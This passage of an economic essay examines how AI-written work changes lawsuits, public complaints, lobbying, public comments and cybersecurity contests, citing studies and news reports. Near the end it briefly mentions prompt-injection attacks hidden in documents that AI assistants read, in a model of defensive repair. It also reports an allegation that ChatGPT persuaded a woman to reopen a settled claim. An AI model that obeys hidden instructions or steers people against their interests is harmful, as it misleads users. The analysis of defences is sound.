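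Almost all of the additional work per case was in the formulaic case types, where entries per pro se case rose by 48 per cent. In the complex types, they rose only from 19.0 to 19.2. Entries per case also rose in cases without any pro se litigant, from 18.2 to 22.5, or 23 per cent. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, and warn that the two sides could end up in an arms race.

Whether litigants are spending more or less on each case depends on how much the cost of an entry has fallen. If it fell by 28 per cent, the 38 per cent rise in entries would use up the whole saving, as the constant-spending result predicts. If it fell by half, spending per case would be about 31 per cent lower. (These are original calculations.) Shah and Levy didn't measure the cost or length of entries, which can range from one-line scheduling notices to briefs of several hundred pages. Many entries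 are also court orders, which litigants don't write. The data therefore show that activity rose, but not how spending changed.

Pro se cases have not become noticeably faster or slower. The share that ended within 180 days stayed within the range seen before the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How the new cases end

When filing takes less effort, people may bring more weak claims and more good ones. Shah and Levy found little change in the mix of results among pro se cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent of them before ChatGPT and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20 to 23 per cent, losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and pro se litigants won less than 1 per cent in both periods.

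With more cases overall, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Shah and Levy do not report what the plaintiffs received.

Stable percentages don't prove that AI made no difference to a plaintiff's chances. Suppose 44 per cent of today's cases are new and settle 19 per cent of the time, while AI has raised the settlement rate in the others from 20 to 26 per cent. The overall rate would be 23 per cent, as in the data. (The numbers are illustrative, apart from the 44 per cent, which is the increase in pro se cases as a share of the 2025 total.)

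Cohen-Sasson compared pro se complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The complaints came from civil rights cases and a broad category called "other statutory", where the pro se share had risen most. Each complaint received a score based on how uniform its sentence lengths were, how often it used words that AI favours, and how varied its vocabulary was. After subtracting the share of complaints that scored as highly before ChatGPT, Cohen-Sasson estimated that 13.9 per cent of complaints not written on a standard court form showed signs of AI.

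People who had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4 per cent of the flagged complaints and 70.2 per cent of the others, so the growth in AI-written complaints does not come only from a few habitual litigants.

The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the rest, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged cases that had finished, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Almost 48 per cent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered the complaint, against 39 per cent of the rest. Many recent cases are still pending, so these gaps could change.

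The higher dismissal rate among flagged cases is consistent with the nearly stable overall rate that Shah and Levy found. Flagged cases made up about 18 per cent of the finished cases in the comparison, so the difference raises the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points (an original calculation).

Win rates are much weaker evidence. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of AI-flagged lawsuits and 8.4 per cent of others. These figures cover only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. Only 47 flagged cases did, so 6.4 per cent represents three wins. Cohen-Sasson concludes only that there is no sign of an advantage.

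To explain why complaints with more citations do worse, Cohen-Sasson points out that federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and AI may be better at adding citations than at drawing out those facts. In the contest model, extra citations may be effort that hardly affects the result. Alternatively, people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI, perhaps because its answers support their view where a lawyer would have advised against suing. The study can't separate these explanations.

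Law360 Pulse reports that Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, and none took the case. He then used AI to write the complaints, and partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. In another case it reports, a plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, which the opposing lawyer believes AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. The opposing lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something with a lawyer's help.

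Litigants without lawyers should be doing better on average if AI had substantially narrowed the gap between them and their opponents. They now settle slightly more often and lose slightly less often, which fits a narrower gap, but they win as rarely as before.

### What AI detectors can establish

Shah and Levy used a commercial detector, Pangram, because Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, had found that it almost never mistook human writing for AI writing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Jabarian and Imas did not test it on legal documents. It adds that detectors in general tend to wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and to miss paraphrased AI text.

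Shah and Levy's sample is evidence against part of this criticism. Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it does not seem to mislabel ordinary legal writing as AI. If it were biased against non-native speakers, it should have flagged their complaints in those years too. Such a bias could explain the later rise only if many more non-native speakers had begun to sue. But the old complaints can't be used to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

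Even with a perfect detector, the figure of 18 per cent for early 2026 would be uncertain. It comes from 36 complaints out of 200, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Georgetown Law describes the sample as self-represented filings, but it includes lawyers' complaints. People without lawyers are underrepresented because the archive relies on uploads, which come disproportionately from lawyers, journalists and researchers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

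A Stanford study, *Detection Objection*, provides stronger evidence that detectors need adjusting for legal text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore built their own benchmark from filings in which judges had found fictitious citations, where AI use was almost certain. They then estimated how many new complaints were more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT.

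By this method, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints showing signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that among complaints filed by people without lawyers, the share rose from 19 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2026. About a third of complaints filed by lawyers also showed signs of AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that the estimates exclude debt collection, so they don't cover the collectors who file in bulk.

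The Stanford estimates also have a weakness, because people who file invented citations may not write like more careful users of AI. Still, the federal and state studies used different methods and documents and all found a steep rise from almost nothing, so the rise is much more certain than any estimate of its size. Neither Pangram's results nor the Stanford estimates show whether a person would have sued without AI.

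### Why the cause is still uncertain

Almost everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of people without it. Shah and Levy accept that they have not identified a causal effect, but they argue that such a sharp break after two decades of stability is hard to explain without AI.

Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. The first is economic hardship. Household debt and missed payments rose over the same period, and the formulaic case types are also the most likely to involve people with little money. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that pro se filings also rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, a period that includes the Great Recession. Georgetown Law puts the increase between 2008 and 2012 at 42 per cent, which is still well below the 79 per cent by which pro se cases in 2025 exceeded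 their earlier average.

Hardship also fits poorly with the fall in pro se defendants. People who can't pay their debts are usually the ones being sued, so a debt crisis should have produced more defendants without lawyers. Such a crisis could still have led some people to sue, for example over how a lender had treated them.

The second explanation is that federal agencies reduced their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving people to bring their own cases. This is harder to dismiss, because it would add plaintiffs in some of the case types that grew. It can't explain why the pro se share had already reached 14.5 per cent in 2024, but it may have contributed to the growth in 2025, when pro se cases rose by about 10,000, compared with about 4,100 the year before.

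Cohen-Sasson's figures also leave room for causes other than AI. The extra pro se filings after ChatGPT's release made up about 35 per cent of all pro se filings in that period. But only a net 9.8 per cent of the pro se complaints in the text sample, including those on court forms, showed signs of AI. Complaints with visible signs of AI could therefore account for less than a third of the increase, even if nobody would have filed them without AI. (This is an original calculation, and the text sample covers only two categories of case.) AI may have had a larger effect than this, because people can ask a chatbot whether they have a claim and then write the complaint themselves. The much higher Santa Clara figures also suggest that Cohen-Sasson's measure misses a lot of AI use.

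An experiment could settle the question more directly. Legal aid organisations could offer an AI drafting tool to a random half of the people who ask them for help, then compare how many in each half sue and what they recover.

### What defendants pay

A new lawsuit costs the defendant money even if the plaintiff spends almost nothing. Employment lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose by 49 per cent in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers (Strom 2026, *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*). Kristin White, a partner at the firm, estimates that these cases cost about 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than a typical employment claim. The plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file many motions and fight harder over discovery.

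The effect on total spending depends on whether these plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not sued at all. Suppose a typical claim costs $50,000 to defend (an invented figure) and a pro se claim costs 12 per cent more. A plaintiff who would otherwise have hired a lawyer adds $6,000 to the defendant's costs but saves the lawyer's fee, so total spending probably falls. A plaintiff who would otherwise not have sued adds $56,000. Since at least half of the extra federal pro se cases appear to be new, the new cases probably raised defendants' total costs by far more than the extra work per case did.

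White's estimate comes from one lawyer and compares pro se cases with typical claims. Pro se cases may have cost more to defend even before AI. Minh Vu, a partner at Seyfarth Shaw, gave Strom a clearer account of a change. In disability discrimination cases against plaintiffs who use AI, the firm received responses to its filings within an hour. Vu said that plaintiffs' lawyers used to consider cost when choosing motions, but these plaintiffs don't have to.

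This resembles the earlier model in which each page burdens the other side, in the case where AI makes pages easy to write but people still have to answer them. In one case that Strom describes, a man sued for the right to register internet addresses such as "a.com". The defendants' lawyers, from Arnold & Porter, asked for more than $210,000 for time spent checking invented citations and responding to what the judge called "bad faith" litigation. The judge awarded them just over $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page brief, most of it motions he had already filed in the lower court.

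Few lawsuits are this extreme, and defence lawyers are more likely to tell reporters about their worst cases. Cohen-Sasson found that almost half of flagged cases ended before the defendant answered, so many probably cost much less to defend, although defendants may still have paid for a motion to dismiss.

White's estimate and the fee award don't show whether clients' total legal bills are rising or falling. A defendant's lawyers may now work faster, but its opponents may also give them more to answer. Even if lawyers' hours fell, clients might not save money, since firms could raise their hourly rates. The best test would use complete bills from insurers or large companies, which pay for many similar cases each year, and would separately count claims that would not have existed before AI.

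### Complaints and planning objections in Britain

Complaining to a public body is often free, so the effort of writing may be almost the only barrier. Making writing easier should therefore have a larger effect there than in a federal court, where AI can't reduce the $405 fee. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported in November 2026 that complaints to British public bodies had grown sharply in number and length, and that many public servants blamed AI chatbots. Staff have had to handle the complaints with no extra budget.

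The reports fit the prediction about entry, but public servants' impressions are weaker evidence than the US court records. Worse service would also increase the number of complaints, but it is a less likely explanation for their increased length, which is closer to what easier drafting should cause.

A company can pay to end a nuisance suit, but a public body that owes every complainant a considered answer has to read each complaint and reply. If its budget is fixed, longer complaints will lead to slower or shorter replies. People with serious complaints would then wait longer, even though measured spending stayed the same.

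Some public bodies are responding with AI of their own. Unpredictable Patterns' *The token race* cites a May 2026 *Financial Times* article on English councils' plans to use AI in deciding planning applications. The councils' reasons included an increase in objections written with AI. The essay predicts a "token race", in which citizens and governments spend more and more on computing to answer each other without either side being better off.

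Planning disputes may not lead to such a race. The main contestants are the developer and the objectors, while the council acts more like a judge. A council that uses AI to summarise objections is reducing its reading effort, k, rather than competing with the objectors. If planning officers decide according to the grounds of an objection, the hundredth letter about traffic should add almost nothing to the first, so objectors would have little reason to keep writing. But if the number of letters sways officers or elected councillors, each side gains by producing more, and easier reading will not stop them.

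The essay's other example, tax enforcement, is closer to the standard contest. A tax authority could use AI to examine every transaction a company makes, and the company could use AI to defend each one. The essay suggests that large companies might deter this because they could match whatever the authority spends, which would leave smaller companies as the easier targets. The unequal-cost model supports part of this argument, since a side that pays more for the same effort will make less of it and lose more often. But the model does not imply that the authority would leave large companies alone, because they also have more tax at stake.

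### Consumers, lenders and insurers

When a consumer sends a company an AI-written letter and the company's software replies, neither side has to spend much. But it is hard to tell from the number of letters who gets paid. Disputes that reach court are easier to observe, and a lender still has to pay someone to answer a lawsuit. Lawyers quoted by Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describe mortgage companies facing a wave of pro se lawsuits that contain invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected.

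Companies' lawyers also impose this kind of burden. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that lawyers for the insurer State Farm apologised for AI errors in a dispute over rebuilding a house after a fire. The homeowner's lawyers discovered that the cited cases did not exist. A homeowner without a lawyer might not have known how to check.

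Cheap legal help from AI can also lead people to reopen disputes they had settled. Strom reports that an insurer sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and fight again over a disability claim she had settled. If this became common, settlements would be worth less to defendants, so they would offer less.

Health insurance may have the most room for new challenges, since patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims under Affordable Care Act plans in 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raised the appeal rate from 1 to 2 per cent and 40 per cent of the new appeals succeeded. Then 400 more patients would win for every 100,000 denials. If the new appeals succeeded as often as existing ones, the effort of appealing had been deterring many patients with good claims, but if almost none succeeded, most of the people who had not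 appealed were probably right to expect that they would lose.

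## Lobbying and public comments

Companies and interest groups spend far less on lobbying in Washington than the basic contest model predicts. They spent about $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count. The Hilltop (2026), Howard University's student newspaper, reports that the increase from 2024 was the largest since quarterly disclosures began. More organisations (2,354) lobbied on the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut taxes and spending, than on any other measure. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to federal deficits over ten years.

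Even if all lobbying spending in 2025 had gone to that one law, it would have equalled only 0.16 per cent of $3.4 trillion. In Tullock's model, two equal sides with r = 1 would together spend 50 per cent. Tullock pointed out this gap, which economists call the Tullock paradox.

The official total leaves out advertising and campaigns that urge the public to write in. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains that it also counts some spending twice. But even ten times the official total would be less than 2 per cent of what this one law added to deficits.

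### Why contestants spend so little

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that campaign contributions are mostly a form of consumption. Individuals gave most of the money, usually in small amounts, and people with higher incomes gave more. They seemed to give because they liked taking part in politics, much as others give to charity. In about three quarters of the tests the paper reviewed, contributions either had no significant effect on how members of Congress voted or had the opposite of the expected effect. The consumption explanation fits contributions better than lobbying, because few companies lobby for enjoyment.

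Hillman and Long report two reasons Tullock gave for why lobbying spending is small relative to the favours at stake. One is that voters punish open favours, so politicians have to grant them in wasteful ways. Tullock's example was a city that runs nearly empty buses because it can't just pay the drivers more. The other is that lobbying often benefits a whole group, including members who contributed nothing.

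The second reason alone could explain very low spending. Suppose two industries, each with 100 equal firms, lobby over a rule worth $100 million to the winning industry, and each firm decides alone what to contribute. A firm gains only $1 million if its side wins. With r = 1, each industry spends $250,000 in total, the same as one firm with $1 million at stake, and rent dissipation is 0.5 per cent. (This is an original calculation.) Trade associations exist partly to overcome this problem by collecting dues.

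Starting to lobby is also expensive. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014) found that few American companies lobbied, that most of those were large, and that 92 per cent of those lobbying in one year did so again the next. They attribute this to the upfront cost of getting involved in politics. When the limit on visas for skilled foreign workers fell sharply in 2004, most of the companies that began to lobby on immigration were already lobbying on other issues. Most companies that had never lobbied stayed out, even if they needed the visas.

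Lobbying money may also do little to change policy. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. The policies were so valuable that the average return on lobbying was still over 130 per cent.

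In Tullock's formula, a low value of r represents a weak effect of this kind. If two equal sides had spent the whole $5.3 billion on the $3.4 trillion law, r would be about 0.003. Doubling one side's spending would then raise its chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 50.05 per cent. (These are original calculations.) The unit cost c still cancels out, so cheaper effort would not change total spending.

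Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, explain why groups may spend little relative to a large prize. In the contests they study, groups divide a prize, such as public funds, and each extra million is worth less to a group than the one before. In their worked example, the value of a share is proportional to its size raised to a power below 1. If that power is one half, a fund 100 times as large attracts only ten times as much spending, so dissipation, the spending as a fraction of the fund, falls to a tenth of its previous level. For very small prizes, spending can exceed the value of the prize, which might help explain why people overspend in experiments.

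This seems more plausible for a group that wants to move a policy towards its own view than for a company, whose shareholders should value the hundredth million as much as the first. But if it is true, it weakens the earlier argument that litigants' response to higher stakes shows how they would respond to cheaper pages. In the formula of Dickson and colleagues, spending rises slowly with the stakes, yet c cancels out when costs are linear. So data showing that spending rises slowly with the stakes would not imply that cheaper effort reduces spending.

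### The 22,000 per cent return

In 2004 Congress temporarily let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examines 93 companies that had lobbied for this tax holiday. They spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or more than $220 for each dollar spent.

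Such a return makes the Tullock paradox look even stranger, but it comes from a campaign that succeeded. If companies had made 221 equally expensive attempts to win equally large tax breaks, and only this one had worked, they would have roughly broken even. Companies that did not lobby could use the tax holiday too, so a company's gain from lobbying was the tax it would save multiplied by the increase in the chance that Congress would pass the holiday. Nobody knows how large that increase was, but if it was half a percentage point, the 93 companies' combined gain exceeded their lobbying spending by about 10 per cent.

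The contest model also produces impressive returns for winners when lobbying is barely profitable. Suppose ten equal firms compete for a licence worth $100 million, with r = 1. Each spends $9 million, so the winner receives about $11 for every dollar it spent. The ten firms together receive only $1.11 for every dollar, and the last dollar that each one spends brings in just one dollar on average. A company deciding whether to lobby more should care about that last figure. (The calculations about returns are original.)

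### Cheap words and scarce access

AI can follow thousands of bills, draft amendments and write a different letter for every legislator. These tasks are part of the upfront cost that keeps companies out of politics, so more companies may start to lobby. But a senator has no more hours for meetings than before, and may trust only people who have given good advice in the past.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimated the value of a personal connection by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 per cent. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more powerful senators. The lobbyists' knowledge of policy did not change when the senator left, so clients must have been paying for access as well as expertise.

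To see what happens when only one of these inputs becomes cheap, suppose that two firms lobby for a $100,000 prize with r = 1. Each approach to a legislator requires a meeting, arranged by a well-connected lobbyist, and a briefing paper. The meeting and the paper cost $5,000 each, so an approach costs $10,000. By the standard formula, each firm spends $25,000, half of it on meetings, and makes two and a half approaches (say, two long meetings and a short one).

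Now AI cuts the cost of a briefing paper to $50. If the price of a meeting stays the same, each firm makes almost five approaches and still spends $25,000, but 99 per cent of it goes on meetings. If legislators have no time for more than the original five meetings, the firms bid up the price. Each firm wants exactly two and a half approaches when an approach costs $10,000, so a meeting ends up costing $9,950. The firms make as many approaches as before and pay the same total, while the lobbyists' income from meetings rises from $25,000 to $49,750. (These are original calculations.)

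The result depends on firms needing both letters and meetings. If a good enough letter could replace a meeting, AI would lead firms to seek fewer meetings and shift spending away from access. In an intermediate case, firms would always divide their budget in the same proportions and get more written material for the money. Lobbying over the wording of a tax law probably resembles the example, because a legislator is unlikely to adopt a technical amendment without talking to someone about it.

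The extra $24,750 is a transfer to lobbyists, so it does not by itself use up resources. But it makes their position more valuable, and people will compete for that position. Hillman and Long describe two-stage models in which political outsiders first compete to become insiders, and only insiders can then compete for rents. Some of the waste could therefore move from writing documents to building careers and friendships in Washington.

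Recent lobbying data show how much clients will pay for access. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that firms with ties to President Trump outgrew established ones in 2025. Ballard Partners, one of the firms with ties to Trump, took in $88.1 million, about three and a half times as much as in 2024. The number of organisations that lobbied rose by almost 12 per cent, but the number of registered lobbyists by only about 5 per cent.

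None of this is evidence that AI shifted the spending, since a new president had taken office, Congress was rewriting the tax code, and tariffs were changing quickly. Bloomberg Government counted 42 per cent more filings on trade than in 2024. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 reached a record at some firms and fell at others. A better test would compare what lobbying firms charge for routine work, such as tracking bills, with what they charge for introductions. If the model is right, routine work should get cheaper and introductions more expensive.

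### The net neutrality comments

Anyone can comment on a rule that a US federal agency proposes. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

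A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign against net neutrality that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 49 cents per comment. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three marketing firms that supplied the comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. One college student also used a script to submit about seven million comments in favour of net neutrality.

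The comments were cheap to produce because they were copies, which also made the manipulation easy to detect. In one analysis of 21.7 million comments, only 6 per cent were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of the total. AI can make every comment different for less than two cents each. This saves little per comment, because the industry campaign paid mainly for names to put on them. The greater change is that investigators can no longer find the fakes by looking for identical texts.

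The FCC repealed the rules, as its majority had already proposed, so there is little reason to think the fake comments decided the outcome. Each side may have felt it had to match the other's numbers. If so, this was an arms race that cost several million dollars and probably didn't affect the decision.

### AI-written letters to legislators

Elected politicians have more reason than regulators to care how many people write to them. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner that tested whether AI could imitate those people. In 2020, they had students write letters for and against policies on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and gave these as examples to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which wrote new letters. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some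 by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. The AI-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could be chance. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by at most about four percentage points.

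Some of the emails contained mistakes that showed a machine had written them. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father. Kreps and Kriner thought a person would have to check the emails for such mistakes, which would limit how cheaply anyone could produce them. That was a reasonable view of GPT-3, but today's models rarely make such errors.

A reply shows only that an office thought the letter probably came from a real person, not that the legislator changed a vote or even read the letter. The experiment also measured what happens when a few AI-written letters arrive among many ordinary ones. If every campaign sent them, offices would give all letters less weight, just as employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to cover letters. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to rely more on polls and town meetings. Attendance at a meeting is harder to fake than letters, so campaigns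 would then have reason to spend money on getting people to attend.

### The Southern California air board

The strongest case that an AI-assisted campaign affected a decision comes from Los Angeles. In June 2025 the region's air quality board voted on a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters by charging fees that started at $100 for a new furnace and $50 for a new water heater. Its staff estimated that cleaner air would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board usually receives fewer than six comments on an item. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

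The *Los Angeles Times* obtained records of the campaign and reported on them in an article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. The plan failed seven to five and would have passed if two of its opponents had changed sides.

But the members had other reasons to vote against it. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, an appeals court had already struck down a gas ban in Berkeley, and the campaign's organiser says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups were also opposed. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members were worried about the cost to owners and the strain on the electric grid. They voted seven to four to consider milder options.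 In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, board members who opposed the plan cite its $7 billion cost and the more than 250 people who spoke against it. The newspaper reports that about 250 people took part in the meeting and that some of them supported the plan.

Politicians seldom admit that a flood of emails changed their minds, so these explanations don't rule out that the emails did. Still, it seems significant that the supervisors chose to cite the speakers, who had given up part of a day to attend.

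It is also unclear how many of the emails were fake, or what AI contributed. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent (an original calculation). CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people. If that is right and all the messages were genuine, about one person in 25 agreed to send one. Most of the work would then have been finding willing people, and AI would have saved them the trouble of writing.

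### Comments on federal rules in 2025 and 2026

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that AI-assisted campaigns were producing large numbers of comments on energy projects and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them. Measurements of how common such comments are have given mixed results.

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* tested 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings with the AI-text detector Pangram. Pangram classified 131 as entirely human-written and only two as entirely AI-written. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the test is weak evidence about mass campaigns. One satellite company's filing appeared to be human-written where it covered the company's own concerns and AI-written on more routine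 points. If so, the company used AI for the parts that required the least expertise.

Schneier on Security mentions a 2025 estimate that AI helped write a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimate seems to come from work by Liang and colleagues on consumers' complaints about financial companies. Those complaints are closer to the letters and lawsuits discussed earlier than to comments on proposed rules.

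Some campaigns still rely on templates. In 2026 the Labor Department proposed to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the main workplace pensions in the United States, to hold assets such as private equity and cryptocurrency. A Bloomberg investigation found that nearly 12,000 supportive comments followed five templates, and that some carried the names of people who had died. More than 30,000 comments opposed the rule. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises the investigation, which did not establish who had organised the supportive comments. The campaign would have been harder to detect if its organisers had used AI to vary the wording.

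Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one, even if every supportive comment was real. The rule nevertheless reached the White House for final review on 5 November, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026). The final text was not yet public and could still reflect some of the objections.

### Whether the count matters

Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments for the government, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of each distinct argument is what matters. They add that few proposals attract more than 100,000 comments.

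*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that commenters give to regulators, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages because earlier work had found that such comments rarely contain anything substantive. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the excluded comments. Filtering by length is sensible when long comments take effort to write, but AI can turn a one-sentence complaint into three pages.

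The number of comments still matters for publicity, and until recently anyone could inflate it without writing anything. Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many others they represented, and added whatever number they typed to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad 2026) describes its authors' test of this on one proposal, where the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules when the true number was about 164,000. GSA, the agency that runs the website, removed the question in September 2026.

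US courts can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant objection, so a campaign that uses AI to write a hundred different technical objections could delay a rule more than one that sends a million identical letters. Each objection takes an official time to answer, and missing one could give opponents grounds to sue. Companies have long paid lawyers and economists to write such comments. AI could let small groups do the same, but Arsenault and Kreps (2026) warn in *Whose voice counts?* that organisations which already dominate the process may also be better at using the new tools. A small group that finds a real flaw in a rule should benefit either way, because the agency has to deal with the flaw whoever points it out.

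## Models of attackers and defenders

When the cost of effort falls equally for attackers and defenders of computer systems, the standard contest model predicts no change in total spending or in the attacker's chance of success. Models of cyberattacks rarely predict this. In some, the lower cost helps the defender, and in others the attacker, depending mainly on how many weaknesses a system has, whether the defender can remove them for good, and how fast the defender reacts to a break-in.

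### How a cyberattack differs from a lawsuit

Firm A can sue only the firm that owes it money, but a criminal group can choose among thousands of companies and decide when to strike. A judge weighs the whole of A's case against the whole of B's, while an intruder may need only one weakness that the defender has missed, such as a software flaw or a weak password. The victim can also have more at stake than the attacker, since criminals who lock a company's files and demand $10,000 to unlock them may cause $100,000 of damage. A company that fixes a software flaw usually doesn't have to fix it again, whereas a lawyer may have to answer the same argument in every new case.

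If the two sides differed only in their stakes, the defender would have the advantage. A defender with ten times as much to lose as the attacker can gain is in the same position as the insurer facing the policyholder, and the attacker would succeed 9 per cent of the time.

The other differences are harder to add up. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Some of them conflict. One is that attackers need only one success, and another is that they must get through every layer of defence. The first describes a company with a single password protecting everything, while the second describes a company that has divided its network into separately locked parts. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. The formal models are useful because each one isolates a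 few of these differences.

### Who finds the holes first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search harder. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what the defender must spend to stop it. In their model, a system has N holes. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the defender fixes every hole it finds. The attacker can use only the holes that the defender missed, and the expected number of these is

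min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of holes the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. The table shows results for a system with ten holes when both sides search equally hard.

| Holes each side finds | Usable holes, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
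| 10 | 0 | 0% |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When each side finds only one or two security holes, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's repairs rarely fix a hole the attacker has found. Once the defender has found most of the holes, the attacker has few left to use.

The last column is an original calculation that assumes each side finds exactly the stated number of holes at random. If the attacker needs only one hole, the defender benefits little until it has fixed them all. When each side has found nine holes out of ten, there is still a 90 per cent chance that the attacker knows about the one the defender missed.

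If AI makes searching a hundred times cheaper and both sides keep their budgets, each could find 500 holes instead of five. The attacker's usable holes would then rise from about five to 250 in a system with 1,000 holes, but fall from almost five to zero in a system with 100 (original calculations). The same fall in price can therefore help either side, depending on how many holes the system has, and nobody knows that number in advance for a large system.

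Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides search independently, which may be less true of AI than of people. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same holes, which favours the defender. In the extreme case of identical tools and equal effort, the attacker never finds a hole the defender has missed. But the defender has to run the tool and install the repair before the attacker attacks.

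They also assume that no new security holes appear during the search. A company that adds software faster than it can check the code will never reach the bottom of the table.

Repairs that close many holes at once bring the end closer. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. Suppose 1,000 such attacks work, and testers try one at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack that revealed it, their formula implies that testers will need about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks belong to ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, about 29 rounds are enough. (The numbers are original.)

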